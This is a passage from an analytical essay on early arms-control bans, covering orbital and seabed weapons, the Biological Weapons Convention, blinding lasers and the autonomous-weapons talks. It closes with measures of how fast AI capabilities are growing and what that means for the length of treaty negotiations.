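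Interest has since revived. In 2018 President Putin presented the Sarmat missile, which Russia says can attack over the South Pole. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that flew most of the way round the Earth before gliding down, though China described the test as a spacecraft trial. American missile defences in Alaska and California mainly guard against attacks from the north, so a southern route may again be worth some loss of accuracy.

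### A nuclear weapon against satellites

In February 2024 the White House said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty, but had not deployed it. American officials later said Russia was working on a satellite that would carry a nuclear device. Putin replied that Russia had always opposed nuclear weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution proposed by the United States and Japan that called on states not to develop such weapons. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained.

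American officials have also pointed to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is high. Russia says the satellite is testing electronics. The officials doubted this explanation and linked the satellite to the weapons programme, though they did not claim it carried a nuclear weapon. The United States has not published enough evidence for outsiders to confirm its claims.

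The effects of such a weapon are better known, because the United States produced them in July 1962. It exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in belts around the planet, and the radiation disabled several satellites over the following months. Buono traces the underlying idea to the physicist Nicholas Christofilos, who had proposed using trapped electrons as a shield against missiles. A similar explosion today could damage thousands of satellites in low orbit, including Russian and Chinese ones.

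If the American claims are correct, a state now wants a weapon that both superpowers thought hardly worth having in the 1960s. Armies have since come to depend on satellites for communications and targeting, and the large commercial networks that Ukraine has used against Russia are hard to destroy one satellite at a time. The old assumption that a few hidden bombs could not change the balance no longer holds, because a single one could now do so much damage.

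### The seabed

The Seabed Treaty, signed on 11 February 1971, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, along with launchers and storage sites built for them, from the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Engineers could probably have built a missile capsule to sit on the seabed, but both superpowers already had missile submarines, which the treaty did not restrict. A submarine was hard to find, as a capsule would have been, but it could also move, return to port for repairs and receive orders more easily.

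The negotiators argued more about equipment that navies already used. The Soviet Union initially proposed banning all military uses of the seabed. The United States refused, partly because it relied on microphones on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines, and the final treaty permits these microphones. Parties may observe one another's activities on the seabed and ask for an inspection if they remain suspicious. Others might notice the ships needed to install and service a large missile base, but a few hidden devices in deep water would be very hard to find.

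No party has publicly accused another of a proven breach. But nobody had a serious programme to give up, so that record supports Firmage and Henry's complaint and is little evidence against the maturity claim.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons spread organisms that cause disease, or toxins, which are poisons that some organisms produce. Unlike bombs in orbit, they had already gone into production. The United States began its programme during the Second World War, with laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and later a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. By 1969 it had developed weapons using anthrax, tularaemia and several diseases meant to disable people without usually killing them. It also had two toxins and stocks of fungi to attack wheat and rice.

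The biological weapons were probably more effective than later accounts suggest. In 1968 an American aircraft sprayed a bacterial toxin near Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. The military measured how the toxin spread and calculated that a single weapon could cause casualties over about 2,400 square kilometres.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep an offensive capability, but Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and the president's scientific advisers favoured ending it.

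They had several military reasons. Most diseases take days to produce symptoms, so biological weapons could not stop an attacking army. Wind and sunlight could ruin an attack, and an infectious disease might spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter or answer a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

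Biological weapons were also worrying because they were cheap. Experts told a UN panel in 1969 that causing civilian casualties over a square kilometre might cost about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological ones. These figures were very rough, but they help explain why a rich nuclear power might want to discourage all development of biological weapons. If poor countries learned from American research that such weapons worked, the United States could lose more than it gained.

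Politics influenced when Nixon gave up biological weapons. Protesters were attacking American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. The decision let Nixon answer some of this criticism while keeping chemical weapons, which his commanders valued more.

The United States decided to give up its biological weapons without a treaty or a Soviet promise, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention. It destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973. The convention therefore cannot have caused American disarmament, although it has made restarting the old programme harder to justify.

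### A ban on purposes

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union resisted until March 1971, and the convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Lamberth and Scharre trace part of its appeal to ancient prohibitions on poison, which gave negotiators a rule to build on. Agreement on chemical weapons took another twenty years, partly because armed forces still wanted them and partly because governments insisted on inspections.

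Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose, not by listing diseases. The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The parties also may not have equipment for delivering such agents in war. A vaccine laboratory can therefore keep a small sample of anthrax, but a state that grows tonnes of the same strain and designs bombs to spread it breaks the convention.

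The wording soon proved useful. In 1973 the American biochemists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could insert foreign genes into a bacterium, which would copy them as it multiplied. Scientists could now hope to give a microbe new properties, such as resistance to antibiotics. The treaty covered altered organisms because it banned hostile purposes, whereas a list of diseases might not have covered them. At their first review conference, in 1980, the parties agreed that Article I was broad enough to cover recent scientific developments.

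This is good evidence that negotiators need not wait until they can describe a weapon precisely. The drafters covered a technology that did not yet exist, and nobody has had to rewrite the rule in more than fifty years.

But purpose is hard to observe. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines may look the same as one that grows them for weapons. Stocks are little help either, because a state can destroy them and start again from a tiny sample. With enough food, bacteria that divide every 30 minutes would grow about a millionfold in ten hours (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000).

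Even honest defensive work can look suspicious. In September 2001 *The New York Times* disclosed that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small production plant from commercial parts and planned to make an altered strain of anthrax. The government said it was studying threats to defend against them. Critics replied that the United States would have treated the same work in another country as a likely violation.

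### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked alongside military laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the network who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Other estimates are lower but in the tens of thousands. According to Alibek, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year in wartime.

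Soviet scientists used the new genetics to try to make disease organisms that resisted antibiotics or escaped vaccines. The molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders that the field had military promise and that the country was falling behind. Some participants later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. This history fits Müller's argument about weapons that planners cannot yet assess. The maturity claim therefore explains the Soviet breach better than it does the treaty's wording.

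The first strong outside evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992. A team under the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

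The scale of the programme became clear only when insiders described it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders confronted Gorbachev with his account, and experts from both countries visited four sites in January 1991. In 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work, and Russia agreed to further visits. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, before foreign experts had gained access to the main military laboratories. The United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

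Iraq also developed biological weapons. It had signed the convention in 1972 but not ratified it when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. Its programme is further evidence that biological weapons appealed to the states that developed them.

### The failure to add inspections

The convention created no inspection body. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself, as Russia can now. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many never submit it.

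Formal negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant facilities and accepted visits to them, and a new organisation could have investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would endanger commercial secrets and American defensive research. Coe and Vaynman describe the same worry about secrets.

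Supporters of the protocol answered that it did not have to detect every secret laboratory, because declarations and visits would have given a cheating state more to hide and a greater risk of contradicting itself. This argument seems reasonable for a programme as large as the Soviet one, but weaker for a small team in a single laboratory.

Talks have moved slowly since then, and in 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and only China joined Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation. That December the convention's parties set up a working group to strengthen it, including by studying verification, and gave the group until their next review conference, due no later than 2027, to finish. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly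 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

### What would show that a ban mattered

The best evidence would be a programme that a government stopped, or refused to start, because of the ban. Records might show a military service asking for the weapon, lawyers objecting, and leaders deciding that keeping the treaty mattered more than the military benefit. It would also help to compare a state's plans before and after it signed, or to check whether it kept to the ban once the weapon became more useful.

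For weapons in orbit, the State Department's 1967 ruling against nuclear missile defences comes closest to showing that the treaty stopped a government from buying a weapon. The ruling shows that the treaty narrowed the Pentagon's choices, but not that the government would otherwise have bought the system. The Joint Chiefs' objections in 1962 are also evidence that the ban had some military drawback. But Quarles had ruled out orbital bombardment in 1958, and FOBS suggests that the Soviet Union could get the main military advantage of orbit without stationing anything there.

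The record on biological weapons rules out the simple version of the "nobody wanted it" objection. When Firmage and Henry dismissed these weapons in 1975, the Soviet Union was spending heavily on them and hiding the evidence. Firmage and Henry judged the demand from what they could see. A lack of visible programmes doesn't show that nobody wants a weapon, because the programmes may be hidden.

The biological weapons ban weakens the case for early limits, because the Soviet Union, which most wanted the weapons, broke it, while the United States had already decided to give them up. Royse would have expected something close to this. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call it oversimplified to suggest that states can never ban a weapon with military value, and the history of battleships supports them. But the Soviet programme shows that a promise does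 little to restrain a government that values the weapon and does not expect to be caught.

The ban had some effect after Pasechnik's defection. Because the Soviet Union had signed it, Britain and the United States could treat the programme as a breach and demand visits to its sites, and Gorbachev could not defend the programme openly as he could a missile force. The visits exposed part of the programme, though the collapse of the Soviet economy and state probably did more to shrink it.

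The convention may have kept other governments from starting biological weapons programmes. Biologists can now read and alter genes far more cheaply than in 1972, yet no state openly claims a right to biological weapons. But many armed forces may still find them impractical, and some states may be hiding programmes. To tell restraint from lack of interest, historians would need the internal records of governments that considered the weapons after signing, few of which are public.

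## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a purpose, which outsiders can seldom observe. The same difficulty arose in two later attempts to limit a weapon early, both under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In October 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on a text that may not be binding.

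### Early disbelief

The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, where the light can be about 100,000 times more intense than at the pupil. FAS notes that even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina used to see fine detail. A stronger one can cause bleeding inside the eye. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and a soldier could aim a similar beam at an enemy's face.

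Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The main campaign began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states opposed the wording, while most had never heard of such weapons and thought they were science fiction. Sweden met the same indifference at the UN General Assembly.

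Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which searched military journals for signs of the weapons and held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. One meeting compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Most experts wanted a new rule, but they disagreed about whether existing law made blinding illegal. Many officials readily accepted that weapons should spare civilians but had trouble accepting limits on what one soldier may do to another. Lasers were precise and did not kill, so two common objections to weapons did not apply.

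The campaigners got their chance in 1993, when France requested a conference to review the convention, mainly to tighten its landmine rules. Sweden pressed hard to have new protocols considered as well. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers, and only the United States opposed having a protocol at all.

### Two weapons close to sale

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet said one of the device's main uses was to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. The manufacturer described it as a way to find and jam enemy optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks the two products helped the campaign, because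 ministries could no longer treat the weapon as a distant possibility.

The American position changed over the summer. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, published details of American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July to ask for a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Secretary of Defense William Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. He also called lasers "absolutely vital" for other military purposes. Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers had until then maintained that blinding enemy soldiers was legal.

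Fear that blinding lasers would spread also gave advanced armies a reason to give them up. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, cites an expert estimate from 1991 that rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 to 30 years at most. The Red Cross expected a blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Britain had similarly turned against aerial bombing in 1907 because it had more to lose from it than to gain.

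Blinding lasers were well past the idea stage before states banned them. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch listed eight countries with reported programmes, though it believed that none had begun full-scale production. British warships had carried a laser to dazzle pilots in the early 1980s, and the United States had sent two laser systems to the 1991 Gulf War without using them. A blinding laser may also have been used before the ban. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that an American soldier lost the sight of one eye in Kuwait after a flash from an Iraqi bunker, and that the Red Cross blamed a laser weapon.

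### What the protocol bans and permits

Delegates in Vienna set aside only four half-days for lasers. On 13 October 1995 they adopted a protocol with these main rules:

| Laser or activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon specifically designed to blind people permanently | Banned |
| Transferring such a weapon to anyone else | Banned |
| Developing, making or storing such a weapon | Not banned |
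| Range-finders and lasers that guide weapons | Allowed, with all feasible precautions against blinding people |
| Lasers used against optical equipment | Allowed, even if they blind someone incidentally |
| Dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily | Allowed |

The protocol protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. The delegates disagreed about what "specifically designed" meant. The United States said it included weapons that had other functions besides blinding, but France took it to mean weapons with no other function. The Red Cross asked for clearer wording, and the final text covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

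Sweden and the Red Cross wanted to forbid blinding people with any laser. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who blinded someone accidentally with a range-finder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that delegates should worry more about the victims. The compromise requires governments to train their forces and take other precautions, but does not directly forbid a soldier to misuse an ordinary laser.

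The exception for optical equipment left another gap, because a laser aimed at binoculars passes through the glass and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury would be deliberate, so the exception should not cover it, but the protocol does not state this explicitly.

Delegates also struggled to define blindness, and settled on eyesight worse than 20/200. Someone with 20/200 eyesight must be 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read from 200. A specialist told them that this scale mainly measures blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some governments still wanted a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule. The protocol therefore combines the 20/200 threshold with a description of permanent, seriously disabling loss of sight.

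Ten states wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The delegates also ran out of time to consider an Austrian proposal for consultations about compliance. The protocol therefore has no inspectors and no procedure for resolving suspected violations.

### Whether the ban has held

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998 and had 109 parties as of 2024 (the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The Red Cross had feared that lasers would blind large numbers of soldiers, but this has not happened in any war since. On 5 October 1995, during the negotiations, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the Laser Countermeasure System, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its weapon from sale.

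The American cancellation is good evidence that the campaign prevented something, because the Army had a working weapon and wanted to buy it. But Congress had already delayed a decision on the production contract, and the Pentagon kept every laser it considered essential. Royse's argument that states give up weapons they can do without therefore fits the case fairly well, although some officers thought the weapon worth having.

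Some laser weapons are harder to judge against the protocol. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, reported that a Chinese newspaper had shown four laser guns, two of them labelled "Blinding Laser Weapon". An American analyst told the outlet that China was presenting the guns as police equipment but could also use them in battle. The label does not prove that the guns blind permanently, and the protocol would not ban making them even if they did.

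A dazzler can also blind at close range. Once a beam of power *P* has spread well beyond its starting width, its intensity at distance *r* is roughly

*E* = 4*P* / (π*θ*²*r*²),

where *θ* is the angle at which it spreads, in radians. Halving the distance makes the light four times as intense. A dazzler that just meets a safety limit at 200 metres would exceed it sixteenfold at 50 metres, unless it reduced its power automatically. The difference between a legal dazzler and an illegal weapon therefore depends partly on how its designers expected soldiers to use it.

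States do use dazzlers. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser, though China denied aiming at the crew. According to SeaLight's *gray zone tactics playbook laser dazzling*, the American military considers dazzlers useful for warning people off without killing them. China has since shown a much larger naval laser, the LY-1. *China’s LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) treats it as a dual-use system that raises urgent legal questions. A laser meant to disable drones and sensors can also damage eyes, and lasers this powerful barely existed when delegates wrote the exception for optical equipment.

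### Landmines at the same conference

The 1995 conference's two main tasks were to agree on rules for lasers and for landmines. It completed only the first, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict. The landmine talks broke down in Vienna. The parties agreed on tighter landmine rules in May 1996, but many governments thought these too weak and negotiated a complete ban outside the convention the following year.

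The same governments, meeting in the same weeks, banned blinding lasers, which were just reaching the market, but could not agree on landmines, which armies had used for generations. This is unusually direct evidence against the maturity claim. It also supports Royse's explanation, because armies relied on landmines and no army yet relied on blinding lasers.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

A weapon is autonomous because of how it selects targets, not because of the kind of machine it is. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that, once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon uses sensors and a description of its targets to select what to attack. The operator may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. A drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

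By this definition, autonomous weapons existed before the talks began. Since about 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Diplomats were therefore trying to set an early limit on newer, more flexible versions of a capability that armed forces already used.

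The parties to the convention held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2015 Human Rights Watch urged them to follow the example of the laser protocol and start negotiating a ban by the end of 2016. Instead they set up a group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven general principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

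The group's working drafts of 2024 and 2025 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because nobody can predict or limit their effects. For other autonomous weapons, the drafts would have required human judgment and control suited to the circumstances, with measures such as limits on targets, area and duration. Anews reports that the experts agreed on a set of elements before the 2026 conference but left their legal status open.

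Most governments wanted to go further. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026. The General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 to 4 that December and another by 166 to 3 a year later. Russia voted against both. The United States supported the first but opposed another in November 2025, which 156 states supported in committee. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Assembly resolutions are not binding, so these majorities could not force Russia or the United States to negotiate.

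### What the main governments want

The United States says existing law covers autonomous weapons and prefers national policies and voluntary standards. Pentagon policy allows these weapons as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Russia also says existing law is enough, and has opposed binding rules more persistently than any other large power.

China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined an unacceptable weapon very narrowly, as one that is lethal, operates without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can learn in unexpected ways. An army would have little use for a weapon it could not stop, so a ban on these terms would require China to give up almost nothing. China abstained in the Assembly's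 2023 vote.

States seeking a treaty generally want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross, which also supports a treaty, would ban unpredictable systems and those that target people directly. Its plan would still allow many weapons that attack ships, missiles and vehicles.

### The conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the convention's seventh review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement and wanted to finish them within a year. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. All 128 parties had to agree on any decision.

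Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, diplomats told reporters, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. The last session ran overnight and ended before dawn on 21 November. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties used a weaker verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have until 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

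The experts will also recommend whether the text should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the parties would decide that at the end and could combine binding and voluntary parts (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

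The decision goes beyond general discussion, because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just a list of elements. But Russia and the United States gave up very little by accepting it, since either can still block the final text.

### What armies built during the talks

The best-known early report of battlefield use came from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces there had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone the year before, and that the drone could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone in that mode.

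The war in Ukraine gave both sides a much stronger reason to automate. Small attack drones usually depend on a radio link, and jamming often cuts it as the drone approaches its target. Engineers therefore added a cheap computer that can follow a target on camera. The pilot selects a vehicle, and the drone finishes the attack even if it loses the signal.

Suppose jamming breaks a drone's link to its operator near the target on 70% of flights, and a drone that is still guided hits 80% of the time (both figures are invented). A drone that misses whenever it loses the link would hit on 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of flights, and one that can guide itself would hit on 80%. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found a similar difference in 2025, reporting that onboard guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

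These drones are not fully autonomous, because a person still chooses the target. In June 2025, however, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons, and outsiders can seldom confirm whether a person or the drone chose the target in a particular strike. Activists quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but armies have not yet deployed them widely.

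Besides automating drones, both armies get around jamming by flying drones that trail a long optical fibre, through which a pilot can stay in control until impact. The fibre limits range and can snag or break. But the success of fibre-controlled drones suggests that the military need for full autonomy may be smaller than the figures for self-guided drones imply.

### Why the results differed

The consensus rule alone cannot explain the difference. Delegates in 1995 also expected to need consensus, and the ban succeeded because the United States, its main opponent, changed its mind a few weeks before the conference. In 2026, several governments with large weapons programmes remained opposed.

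Powerful states probably expect much more from autonomy than anyone expected from blinding lasers. A blinding laser would have given infantry one more way to disable an opponent. Autonomy could help almost any weapon work despite jamming, react faster than a person could, or operate in numbers too large for pilots to control. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2015 that blinding lasers would not have changed warfare much and that fully autonomous weapons might. It argued that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. The group may be right about the danger, but the weapons' potential to change warfare also gives powerful states a stronger reason to refuse a ban.

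The laser protocol also dealt with a fairly narrow weapon. Delegates could exempt range-finders and guidance lasers because armies didn't need those devices to blind anyone. The useful part of an autonomous weapon is much harder to separate from the part that worries people, because its military value often comes from attacking when no human can direct it. A rule against autonomous weapons attacking people, as the Red Cross proposes, would be clearer than a ban on autonomy in general. But soldiers often travel in the vehicles that these weapons could still attack under the rule.

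Compliance would also be harder to check for autonomous weapons than for blinding lasers. Doctors can recognise laser injuries and survivors can describe the attack, but investigators cannot tell from a crater whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. Two drones that look identical may run different software, which their owner can change in minutes. Inspectors who examined the code might also learn how to hide from the weapon, which is the conflict between checking and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

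Verification does not explain the laser ban, however, because the protocol has no verification provisions. Armies use lasers widely, and a blinding weapon can look much like a dazzler, so under Vaynman and Volpe's theory such a limit would have poor prospects. The ban has lasted anyway, probably because it required little of its parties and did not restrict production. States would be much more tempted to break a similar promise about autonomous weapons.

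### Whether waiting helped

Waiting helped the campaign against blinding lasers. Few officials took the weapon seriously in 1986, but by 1995 they could read a sales leaflet for it. Armies had not yet bought it in large numbers, so they had little to give up. Autonomous weapons have had no similar period when the weapon was clearly real but not yet widely bought, because engineers have automated navigation, recognition and guidance one step at a time.

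Long discussion has made some terms easier to define, but the parties have agreed less on limits. The experts began without a shared idea of what an autonomous weapon was, and by 2026 they had agreed on elements of a possible text. Thöni said the parties must still settle in the next two years which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

It is less certain that waiting made agreement harder. The change in the American vote between 2023 and 2025 is consistent with that view, but the American government had also changed by 2025. Both armies in Ukraine now have practical reasons to keep developing autonomy, but Russia and the United States resisted a binding treaty long before it was clear from the war how useful these weapons could be. An earlier proposal might therefore have failed too.

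Ukraine's position complicates the argument from usefulness. The country needs better drones more urgently than almost any other, yet according to the Ukrainian news site LB, it was among the states that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol. A country may want a weapon for its current war and still prefer a rule that would also bind its enemy.

Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where Russia could not block a text. Supporters of the landmine ban did this, but the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries would leave the largest programmes unrestricted.

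## How fast AI is changing, and whether a plateau is in sight

The experts on autonomous weapons have until 2028 to write their text, and frontier AI may change a great deal in those two years. Its progress is harder to measure than a warship's tonnage or a missile's range, because the same model may write excellent software but plan a research project badly. Researchers who want a single figure for general progress rely mainly on two measures.

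### The time horizon and the capabilities index

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

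*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a 4-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes an employee two days. The test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people who set the human times were new to each problem, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

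The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from several dozen tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 model, released in August 2025, scores 150. The ECI covers more kinds of work than the time horizon, but a point on it has no everyday meaning.

### Readings to December 2026

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for a series of leading models. Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI made the others.

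| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few overall to establish an upper bound. In May 2026 METR added an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

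*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a new round of METR's tests. The round included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so it does not replace a direct measurement.

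The ECI has risen steadily. Epoch AI finds that the best score has climbed by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every 4.3 months.

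METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the period. It is about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent values. Four months is now a common estimate for the recent trend.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), partly supports this criticism. It found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. It could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also affect the doubling time. The speed of improvement is therefore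 better established than the level models have reached.

### What could change during a negotiation

The SALT I talks took 30 months from the first session to the signing. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/*d* over *m* months of talks. At four months per doubling, it would double 7.5 times during talks as long as SALT I.

| Negotiation | Length in months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
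|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current mandate on autonomous weapons | about 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| SALT I | 30 | 20-fold | 180-fold |
| Talks that led to the 1963 test ban | 57 | 280-fold | 19,000-fold |

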